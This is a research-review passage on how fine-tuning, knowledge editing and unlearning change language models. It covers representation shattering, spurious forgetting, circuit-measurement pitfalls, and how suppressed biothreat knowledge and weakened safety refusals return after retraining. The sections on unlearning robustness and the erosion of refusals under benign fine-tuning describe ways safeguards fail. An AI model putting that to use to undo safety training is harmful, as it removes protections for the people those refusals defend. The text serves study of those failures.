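### Editing one fact and damaging others

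Knowledge editing replaces a single fact by changing a model's weights directly, instead of training on many examples. It contrasts usefully with fine-tuning because the intended change is small. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues investigated why such edits often damage a model's other knowledge in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2025).

Nishi and colleagues used a toy world of 2,048 numbered entities arranged in three different circular orders. Each fact states which entity lies one to four places from another in either direction. A two-layer transformer trained on these facts recalled at least 93.7% of them in each order, and its internal representations of the entities formed rings. They then used an editing method called ROME to give an entity a false neighbour, between one and four places from the true one.

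To measure the damage to a ring, they listed the distances between all pairs of entities in a matrix D, before and after the edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

R is zero if every distance stays the same. They call a large distortion "representation shattering". The name suggests a broken shape, but a change in size alone also raises R. If an edit doubled every distance, the ring would be intact and R would be 1.

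The table shows the results for facts that the editing method was supposed to protect, using ROME and a later method, MEMIT.

| Places moved | ROME: change in accuracy | ROME: R | MEMIT: change in accuracy | MEMIT: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 points | 1.80 | −1.8 points | 1.86 |
| 2 | −66.7 points | 20.84 | −48.7 points | 7.31 |
| 3 | −75.5 points | 25.32 | −57.2 points | 7.66 |
| 4 | −75.4 points | 27.28 | −58.5 points | 7.50 |

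Nishi and colleagues conclude that shattering grows with the distance of the edit. Most of the growth happens between distances of one place and two, and with MEMIT there is little beyond that. Editing one fact in one layer could ruin the model's memory of most others. This is a clear counterexample to the idea, suggested by Jain and colleagues' testbed, that a localized change leaves the rest of a model intact.

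In a separate experiment, they corrected facts that the model had learned wrongly. This also lowered accuracy, by about 22 points on average, and R accounted for most of the variation between edits in the size of the drop (r² = 0.905). This correlation comes from the toy model, not from Llama.

The test on a real model used the months of the year, whose representations form a ring in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to edit the model's answers to prompts of the form "January is followed eight months later by the month of". They moved the answers one, two or three months earlier, making 36 edits at each distance. As the distance grew, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a general reasoning benchmark, gradually fell.

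This reproduces the direction of the toy result, but with only three distances and one kind of fact. The accuracy measure also differs. In the toy model, the lost facts were about the same entities whose ring had broken, while MMLU-Redux covers many subjects. A distorted ring of months is very unlikely to make a model get a chemistry question wrong. More likely, the distortion is one visible sign of damage that affects much of the model. Larger edits might simply require larger weight changes, which a control with edits of equal size could have tested.

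Two smaller experiments used other models. The ring of months also broke in Mamba-2.8B, a language model that is not a transformer. In GPT-2 XL, Nishi and colleagues moved 25 European cities to the wrong country. Choosing the country furthest away in the model's representations gave an R about 15% higher on average than choosing the nearest. This difference agrees with the hypothesis but is tiny compared with the jump in the toy model.

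### Forgetting that is not a loss of knowledge

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that a model which seems to have forgotten something often still has the knowledge and has lost only the ability to apply it to a task. They call this spurious forgetting.

The toy model learned the biographies of 100,000 invented people, including their birthdays, universities and employers. It then learned to answer questions about those people, and finally about 20,000 new ones. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

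To see whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on questions about half of the original data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and was still 96% when they started retraining from the end of the last stage. The retraining data did not contain the tested answers, so the model could not have relearned them. This is a better test of preservation than the speed of recovery, because it doesn't need a comparison model that never had the knowledge. But it uses a lot of retraining data, so it provides little evidence of how easily a capability returns.

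Zheng and colleagues tested the real model differently. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in sequence and observed that accuracy on a task could drop, sometimes to zero, and then rebound during later training. Spurious forgetting would produce this pattern, but real tasks overlap, so later training could also have retaught the model some of what it had lost.

Their main experiments on real models instead tested a remedy, which was to freeze the lowest layers during training, because the toy model's weight changes suggested that the problem starts there. The table gives accuracy on the original people for the toy model and average scores after the final task for the real models. Because the rows use different measures, scores can be compared only within a row.

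| Setting | Nothing frozen | Best result with frozen layers | Six layers frozen throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy biographies | 11.2 | 44.2 (seven layers) | Not listed |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight varied tasks | 47.4 | 53.2 (three layers) | 51.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, edited facts | 62.5 | 70.9 (one layer, after the first task) | 51.5 |
| Pythia-410M, new concepts | 36.0 | 42.2 (two layers, after the first task) | 30.3 |

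Zheng and colleagues take the improvements as a sign that spurious forgetting occurs in these models too. However, freezing layers limits how much a model can change, so it could also reduce genuine loss of knowledge. The best number of layers to freeze differed between settings, and freezing six gave worse results than freezing none in two of the three real-model cases. The remedy partly carried over, but checking the explanation requires the held-out test, which researchers could run on a real model by first teaching it invented facts.

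### One measure fitted in both settings

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, came closest to a full pairing. They looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets during fine-tuning and settled on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the fine-tuned one, and the sum covers all possible answers y to an input x. The sum was averaged over inputs from the *new* task, so one can predict the damage to old skills without testing them.

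The toy model was a small image classifier that learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits and to recognize clothing. Further training on the digits alone made it forget the clothing. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this model and 71% in Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the estimates, which is plausible, but a second factor that KL divergence doesn't capture could also lower the figure for Qwen.

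The toy-model experiments also compare KL with other measures. The size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation, depending on how it was measured, and changes in activations explained 52% to 55%. This is a reason for caution about GPT-2's toxicity results, where nearly unchanged weights are part of the case for preservation. The comparison covers only the image classifier, so the ranking might not hold in language models.

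Other groups have since tested the measure, and it predicted forgetting less well. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. A linear fit would therefore explain 27% of the variation in forgetting, although Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, reported eight correlations for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Five were positive and three were negative, ranging from −0.55 to +0.54. Each was calculated from only six points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant. These results neither support nor refute the measure.

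When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on invented news stories, its mathematics score fell by 25 points, while its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, fell by just over one. KL divergence on the news stories is a single number, so it can't explain this difference. How much a skill had gained from post-training seems to matter. Post-training had raised the mathematics score by 22 points and the reasoning score by four, and in all four models they tested, the skills that had gained most from post-training tended to lose most in the later fine-tuning.

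### What the four pairs establish together

Each real model reproduced at least part of the pattern seen in the corresponding toy model, so these patterns do not arise only from synthetic data. The explanations for the patterns have less support, because the experiment that best tested each one was run only on the toy model.

| Study | Carried over to the real model | Stronger test available only in the toy |
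|---|---|---|
| *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* | Clusters and the geometry of the weight change | Safety training separated from instruction tuning |
| Nishi and colleagues | More distortion with larger edits | Distortion compared with accuracy on the same set of facts, over many edits |
| Zheng and colleagues | Rebounds in accuracy, benefits from freezing layers | Recovery of facts absent from the retraining data |
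| Shenfeld and colleagues | The link between KL divergence and forgetting | Comparison with rival predictors |

The paired studies make it more likely that real models retain much of the knowledge they appear to forget, though the direct evidence still comes from experiments with toy biographies. The studies give less support to the idea that small changes are safe, since a knowledge edit confined to one layer can still do widespread damage.

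## Checking whether the measurement explains the disagreement

Two studies can disagree about fine-tuning even if their models changed in the same way, because the circuit identified in a trained language model is only an estimate.

Even in a compiled model, where the program fixes the algorithm, the circuit depends on how the researcher tests it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied the compiled model that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its connections matters only because it gives an attention head each token's position. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input (resampling) changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input. Replacing it with zero (zero ablation) removes the positions and breaks the model. The connection therefore belongs to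 the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. An earlier evaluation had tested three search methods that relied on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score edges and compared all three with the resampling circuit instead, and all three methods recovered it perfectly.

### Choices that change the answer

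The kind of ablation matters in real models too. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to help it answer questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons are active at nearly the same level whatever the country, so they probably carry no information specific to the question. This matters for the wrapper claim because Jain and colleagues zero-ablated neurons by deleting them, while many studies of real models use corrupted prompts.

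Switching from nodes to edges can raise or lower a score. The Mary-and-John circuit scored 87% when its discoverers ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores were substantially higher, and in one version the median was well over 100%, meaning the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with automatically discovered circuits, where keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, as many studies do, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges.

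The search method also matters, because path patching measures the effects that EAP-IG only estimates. Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and checks the output. On a copying task in Pythia models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size recovered 2–15%. EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so its top edges may not form a working path.

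Accuracy and divergence can also lead to different conclusions. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1, and its circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Accuracy is unchanged because the right answer still comes first, but the KL divergence is 0.23. In practice this may matter less than the other choices. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that divergence and the rate of changed answers were highly correlated in all its experiments.

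The cut-off for keeping edges affects the overlap between circuits even when nothing else differs. Two random selections that each contain a share p of all edges have an expected overlap of about p / (2 − p), where 1 means identical. That is 0.03 for circuits with 5% of the edges and 0.18 for circuits with 30%. A study that keeps more edges will therefore tend to report more reuse.

Finally, the circuit a search finds depends on the prompts. Méloux and colleagues resampled the data 100 times and repeated the whole search each time, and small changes in the data or settings gave very different circuits. Part of this variation is real, since even exact patching scores for one edge differ a lot from prompt to prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes replacing EAP-IG with CEAP, whose circuits are at least as stable when the data change. It also reports that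 different prompt templates activate different circuits, a difference that a more stable method can't remove.

### An invented example

An imaginary model has two early heads, A and B, and two later heads, C and D. The table gives made-up importance scores for its edges before and after fine-tuning.

| Edge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| A to D | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| B to C | 0.09 | 0.11 |
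| B to D | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| C to output | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D to output | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With a cut-off of 0.10, the circuit has four edges both before and after fine-tuning. It contains the same four heads each time, so a study of nodes reports the same circuit. A study of edges reports a new circuit, because two edges dropped out and two were added. Only two of the six edges found in either circuit are in both, an overlap of 0.33. On the measure that Wang and colleagues used for arithmetic, the change rate is 0% for nodes and 100% for edges. Yet no score moved by more than 0.02, and with a cut-off of 0.08 the two edge circuits would be identical.

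Neither verdict shows whether the algorithm changed. Swapping the connections of A and B makes no difference if both pass on the same information, but it could matter a great deal if A carries the tens digit of a number and B the units.

### How consistent and specific are real circuits?

Li and Subramani measured two properties that researchers assume when they claim a circuit was reused or rewired. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit would. They tested six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and Mary-and-John, in five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. They took the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 examples per task, and defined the task's circuit as the units that were selected in at least half of the examples. They did this separately for whole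 components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and individual MLP neurons, using two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Measure | Search method | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Same | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
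| Same | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are consistent but barely specific, and neuron circuits are the reverse. Features from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more interpretable parts, behaved much like neurons in the one model tested.

This weakens claims of reuse, because the components that EAP-IG finds before and after fine-tuning would probably turn up for an unrelated task too. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. This problem affects the box experiment less, since it compared attention heads and tested what they did. Addition is also a partial exception. Removing the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks.

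Claims of rewiring face the opposite problem, since the important neurons already differ from one sum to the next in an unchanged model. Li and Subramani did not compare edges, but Makou and colleagues did. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models performing one task, copying a token from earlier in a sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were in the pretraining data. The circuits had clearly different edges, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones and vice versa. In the four larger models, the edges shared across most frequency bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of circuit performance.

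A test that never finds a difference would give the same result, so Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, and the same analysis then found differences in both structure and function.

Other work suggests that one behaviour can have several valid circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports multiple circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour with no errors. Yavuz found something similar in three small language models, using two-step questions such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar. Changing 12 selected neurons made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each produce this change alone.

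Differences in measurement could therefore produce much of the contrast between the box and arithmetic results. To find out, a researcher would need to run both analyses on the same pair of models. Makou and colleagues' transfer test would also help: the researcher could run the edges found after fine-tuning in the original model, and the original edges in the fine-tuned one. If both sets worked equally well in both models, the apparent rewiring would be weak evidence of how the computation had changed.

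### Crosscoders and features that only look new

A crosscoder avoids comparing two separately estimated circuits. It learns one dictionary of features for both models, usually from their activations at a single layer on the same text. Leaving out constant terms, it reconstructs the two models' activations as

h_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ · bⱼ and h_tuned ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ · tⱼ

Here fⱼ is how active feature j is, and bⱼ and tⱼ are its directions in the base and fine-tuned models. If bⱼ is near zero and tⱼ is not, the feature appears to be new. Early crosscoders kept the dictionary sparse with a penalty of Σⱼ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖tⱼ‖).

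Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this penalty can make shared features look new in two ways. If a feature is present but weaker in the base model, training may shrink bⱼ to zero because this lowers the penalty by more than it adds in reconstruction error. The crosscoder may also split a shared feature into two that each seem to exist in only one of the models. Splitting doesn't increase the penalty. With an activity of 2 and directions of length 1, the penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 for the shared feature and 2 + 2 = 4 for the separate ones.

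To detect these errors, they measured how well each supposedly new feature explained the *base* model's activations, compared with the tuned model's. In Gemma 2 2B, the original kind of crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as unique to the chat version, and most failed the test. The proposed fix, BatchTopK, drops the penalty on length and keeps only the most active features in each batch of text. Most of the features it labelled as new passed the test.

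The corrected version still can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. This seriously limits its use for testing the wrapper claim, since a wrapper could work by switching old features on or off in new situations.

Crosscoders can also make the reverse mistake and miss real changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that the changes from narrow fine-tuning are too small and rare to be among the most active features, so even BatchTopK misses them. Their version reserves most of the dictionary for differences and adds a loss for failing to predict h_tuned − h_base. They tested it on ten model organisms, which are language models that researchers fine-tune to have a known unusual property. In all ten, they found features that could strengthen or suppress the trained behaviour.

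Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead reserve part of the dictionary for each model alone. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts that were unique to one model, but it usually produced more false positives, some of them shared concepts. They consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than a false alarm. The tradeoff is worse for deciding whether fine-tuning created anything new, because the error to avoid there is labelling a shared concept as unique.

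### Calibrating on models with known circuits

InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, lets researchers check a circuit-finding method against a known answer in a model with fairly natural weights. It has 85 small transformers based on compiled programs and one based on a simplified version of GPT-2's Mary-and-John circuit.

To build each model, they assigned every step of a known algorithm to a component of a new transformer. During training, they pasted activations from one input into a run on another, in both the transformer and the algorithm, and penalized any difference between the two outputs. They also pasted activations into the components with no assigned step and penalized any change in the output. Without this second penalty, those components took over part of the computation. The resulting weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained transformer.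 A circuit search on the new transformer also behaved more like one on an ordinary transformer than a search on a compiled model did.

Calibration on these models shows how often a method includes wrong edges or misses right ones, but not that the method will do as well on a real model. In the main evaluation, on 16 of the models, EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, yet on the Pythia copying task it did far worse. Each InterpBench model performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition. Even the known circuits depend on the type of ablation, since the output changed when Gupta and colleagues set components outside those circuits to zero.

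Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on InterpBench won't give faithful results in the most advanced models. This is reasonable, except for some gradient-based methods. Training left the InterpBench models with unusually small gradients, which may explain why these methods did badly, and they might do better on an ordinary model.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark and trained a network on its known circuits to predict unseen ones. The network's median score on 16 held-out cases was 0.946, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic models like those in the benchmark, and know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

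Researchers studying fine-tuning also need to know how often a method shows a change that did not happen. To test this, they could use InterpBench's training method to give two transformers with different starting weights the same algorithm in the same components, then see how different their circuits appear.

### A checklist for comparing a toy result with a real one

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, propose standards for explaining how a model changed between versions, including matched measurements, causal tests and placebo controls. Combined with the results above, they suggest these checks:

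1. Use the same units, search method, ablation and score in both models, and try several cut-offs.
2. Repeat the search on the unchanged model with fresh prompts. Fine-tuning has to lower the overlap below this level before it counts as evidence of rewiring.
3. Find the circuit for an unrelated task. The overlap before and after fine-tuning has to be higher than the overlap with this circuit before it counts as evidence of reuse.
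4. Fine-tune a copy of the model on irrelevant data, as a placebo, and measure how much its circuit changes.
5. Run each circuit in the other version of the model, keeping only the selected edges.
6. Patch activations to check what the shared components do.
7. Run the whole comparison on models with known circuits, including one pair that differs and one that does not.

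## Training strength, duration and how fast a capability returns

Two studies that measure a change in the same way can still disagree because one trained harder. Their training can differ in four ways. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update, and the number of fine-tuning steps sets how many times they move. The length of pretraining determines how much the model has learned before fine-tuning starts. Only some methods include a reference penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its original version.

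Jain and colleagues varied the learning rate by a factor of 100 in their counting testbed. The testbed is a better guide to the effects of learning rate than to those of long fine-tuning runs, heavy pretraining or penalized methods such as DPO.

### Does the penalty spread the change?

DPO made tiny changes throughout GPT-2, whereas Jain and colleagues had found wrappers in late layers. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the reference penalty explains the difference by discouraging any single weight from moving far, so that training has to combine many small changes, while ordinary fine-tuning can make a few large ones. Their experiment can't test this because the two studies also used different models and data.

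The mathematics of DPO gives some reason for doubt. The loss contains no term for the size of the weight changes, and the frozen original model appears only in the ratios P and N. For one training pair, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β · σ(β log N − β log P) · [∇log π_θ(y₊ | w) − ∇log π_θ(y₋ | w)]

The term in brackets sets the direction in which the pair pushes the weights, and it doesn't depend on the reference model. The reference model affects only the factor in front, σ, which sets the strength of the push. At the start of training, σ is 0.5. Once the harmless continuation is twice as likely as before and the toxic one half as likely, σ is 0.465, so the push is 7% weaker. The push fades towards zero as the model learns the pair. The reference model therefore affects when training stops, but it is hard to see why that would spread the change from the late layers to all of them. The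 GPT-2 experiment had a low learning rate and a short run, which would also keep every change small.

Some methods add an explicit KL penalty, but KL divergence compares models' output probabilities, not their weights. A model with one altered late layer could have the same KL divergence from the original as a model with a thousand tiny weight changes.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* tested DPO on a synthetic model, but the stronger separation of safe from unsafe prompts also appeared with unlearning, whose loss has no reference penalty. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because the comparison measured how far apart the prompts moved and not how many components changed.

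Evidence from large real models also suggests that dropping the KL penalty does not make changes more local. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO left 81.4% of the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model exactly as they were, and that KL penalties had little effect on the share of weights that changed. Supervised fine-tuning normally has no such penalty, yet it changes far more weights than DPO did, leaving only about 5–15% unchanged according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025).

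These counts don't settle whether fine-tuning's changes are localized. The 18.6% of weights that DPO changed is still about 1.5 billion, and a count doesn't show which layers they are in. Models also store their weights with limited precision, so very small updates can round to zero, and training at a low learning rate can appear to change few weights. More importantly, Jain and colleagues tested localization by function, and deleting a few neurons might restore an old skill even if training had altered every weight slightly.

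By that functional standard, GPT-2 and the testbed are more alike than the conjecture assumes. When Lee and colleagues strengthened seven toxic key vectors in the DPO-trained model, its toxicity rose to 0.458, about the level before DPO. Strengthening a few components was therefore enough to cancel the effect of a change spread over the whole network. This result doesn't show where DPO changed the model, because they amplified old components instead of removing new ones.

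The conjecture is still possible but has little support. A proper test would train one synthetic model on one set of pairs and vary only β, which controls how close DPO keeps the model to the original.

### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

In the testbed, the longer a model has practised a skill, the better that skill generally survives fine-tuning. But Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that long pretraining can also have the opposite effect.

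Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from checkpoints saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. After instruction tuning, however, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It performed about as well as a model pretrained on half as much text. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining, and did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

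The OLMo checkpoints all came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. To avoid this problem, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, lowering the learning rate to zero in each run. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise damaged its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate on mathematics, code or question answering produced the same pattern.

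A simplified two-layer network suggests why. It learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Let σₙ be the strength of the nth feature, d the number of inputs and γ the size of the noise. Learning that feature changes the loss measured after adding noise by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ) · σₙ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, the term 2dγ² equals 2. A feature of strength 5 can lower the loss, but one of strength 1 raises it by at least 1. Each feature helps the undisturbed network but also increases the damage that noise can do. Eventually the remaining features are too weak for their benefit to outweigh the added damage.

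A testbed with a short or simple pretraining stage may therefore understate how much fine-tuning disrupts. A model trained on trillions of tokens of web text has many more weak features to lose than one that knows five kinds of task on artificial strings, so a weight change that looks minimal in the testbed could damage some of those features in the web-trained model. A small model is enough to test this, since the longest runs with 30 million parameters used about 4,300 tokens per parameter, more than the roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B.

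This is compatible with the testbed result that practice protects a skill. Jain and colleagues followed one well-practised skill, whereas Springer and colleagues measured general performance, which includes much that a model has barely learned. Some of the loss could also be reversible. Springer and colleagues did not test this by retraining the damaged models to see how quickly they recovered.

They also added a penalty to the simplified network's loss that grows with the network's distance from its pretrained version. The damage then set in later, but the network learned the new task less well. This makes it plausible that penalties affect how much of the pretrained model survives, whether or not they affect where the changes occur.

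### Safety scores do not simply fall with more fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) often found that longer fine-tuning did not weaken refusals further. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, for five passes (epochs) through each. After every epoch, they asked 1,840 safety questions and had an automated judge flag harmful answers.

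Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two epochs, then less common. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they were at the start, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest model finished with a higher average rate of harmful answers than it started with. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know what causes the recovery. The refusal mechanism might have survived the early disruption and become active again, which would fit the preservation claim, but nobody examined the models' internals to check.

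The way safety was measured could also explain part of the pattern. Models trained on multiple-choice science questions started answering safety questions with single letters, and the judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The Qwen-8B checkpoint that scored best on the science task had a harmfulness rate of 36%, up from 7% before fine-tuning. The results also depended on which safety questions were used, since Llama-8B looked safer on one benchmark and less safe on another after training on school mathematics.

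A study that tests safety after one epoch of fine-tuning could reach the opposite conclusion from one that tests after five, even with the same model and data. Neither result would show whether the model still stored the old behaviour.

### Why fast relearning is ambiguous

Revival is easiest to test in real models through unlearning, which is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers then retrain the model briefly to see whether the knowledge returns, and it usually does. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Ignorance* that earlier safeguards against such retraining consistently fail within several hundred steps. They open their paper by quoting Jain and colleagues' revival claim.

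However, the knowledge may return because the retraining data contains the answers, or because related knowledge makes the missing part easy to learn. A model trained on a lot of biology will probably learn medicine quickly even if it was never trained on medical texts.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, give an example of the first problem. After 100 rounds of unlearning at a low learning rate, Yi-6B's accuracy on the material it was supposed to forget had dropped from 78.9% to 9.1%. Retraining on the same material then raised it to 80.0%, slightly above the original score, so the retraining may well have taught the model something new. The scores don't show how much of the remaining 70-point gain came from old knowledge.

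Retraining on harmless data that leaves out the answers is more informative. *BLUR* (2025) reports that this also brings back some unlearned knowledge, and more of it when the retraining data overlaps with the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the recovery to similar syntax. These explanations are hard to separate because texts on the same subject often have similarly structured sentences.

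*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also sets out the ideal comparison, a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten data. If both models receive the same retraining, the suppressed model's head start is

H = (training the never-trained model needs) / (training the suppressed model needs)

An H of 1 means the suppressed model has no advantage. In the counting testbed, H was about 1.5 for weakly relevant skills and between 4.5 and 45 for strongly relevant ones.

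### Models that never saw the knowledge

Lee, Foote and colleagues ran the cleanest version of this test in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained one 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's output probabilities until the two models behaved almost identically, even on Korean text.

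When both models then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A new network with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the control. Copying another model's outputs therefore doesn't explain the faster learning, and the advantage must have come from what Korean pretraining had left in the weights. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result.

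This is strong evidence that training a model to match the right outputs doesn't necessarily erase what it knew. It doesn't show whether the model kept Korean vocabulary and grammar or only general features that make Korean easier to learn. Also, half the pretraining text was Korean, a far larger share than a dangerous subject would normally have.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that the size of the head start depends heavily on the control. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They applied a leading unlearning method to a model trained on unfiltered text, and compared it with models pretrained on text filtered in three different ways to remove medicine. They then trained all of these models on medical papers until each matched the original unfiltered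 model.

| How the control avoided medicine | Head start of the unlearned model |
|---|---|
| Removing whole documents about medicine | 1.5 |
| Keeping medical words visible but not training on them | 3 |
| Replacing medical words with a blank marker | 13 |

The document filter missed a good deal of medical text. The resulting model predicted medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with about a thirtieth of the compute. The model trained with blanked-out words matched one trained on unfiltered text with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. A control that has already learned some medicine relearns faster, so the unlearned model's head start over it looks smaller.

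Document filtering probably understates how much medical knowledge the unlearned model kept, while the strictest control, blanking out medical words, may overstate it. A model that has never seen those words has to learn them as well as the facts, so some of the 13-fold gap could come from vocabulary.

### Evidence from a larger model

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats, and applied post-training suppression methods to the model that had seen them. The models trained without those documents resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of retraining on the subject, more than ten times as much as the suppressed models.

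A simpler experiment in the same study is better evidence that the suppressed models still stored the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained the suppressed and filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The suppressed knowledge quickly came back, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Since the text didn't teach the filtered models the missing facts, the suppressed models must have kept them. Zheng and colleagues used the same reasoning in their test with toy biographies.

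These results support the view that a real language model preserves suppressed knowledge and that training can revive it, for this kind of knowledge and these methods of suppression. They are weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, which may change a model more or less than a method designed to hide one subject. The filters also removed over 8% of the pretraining documents, so the filtered models differed in more than their knowledge of biological threats.

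The result may not apply to toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had pretrained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. These did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn without specific knowledge. If so, the quick return of toxicity after DPO is weak evidence that the behaviour was still stored, because a model trained on few insults might learn them nearly as fast. The unchanged toxic vectors in GPT-2 are better evidence that it was still stored.

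### When the old capability stops coming back

Xu and colleagues looked for the point where relearning fails. They applied up to 100 unlearning requests in a row to Yi-6B, at different learning rates, then briefly retrained it on all the forgotten data. The table shows accuracy on that data and on data the model was meant to keep. Gradient ascent pushes the model away from the forgotten text, and negative preference optimization (NPO) does so more gently, using the original model as a reference.

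| Method | Learning rate | Requests | Forgotten material, after unlearning | Forgotten material, after retraining | Kept material, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | | 78.9% | | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
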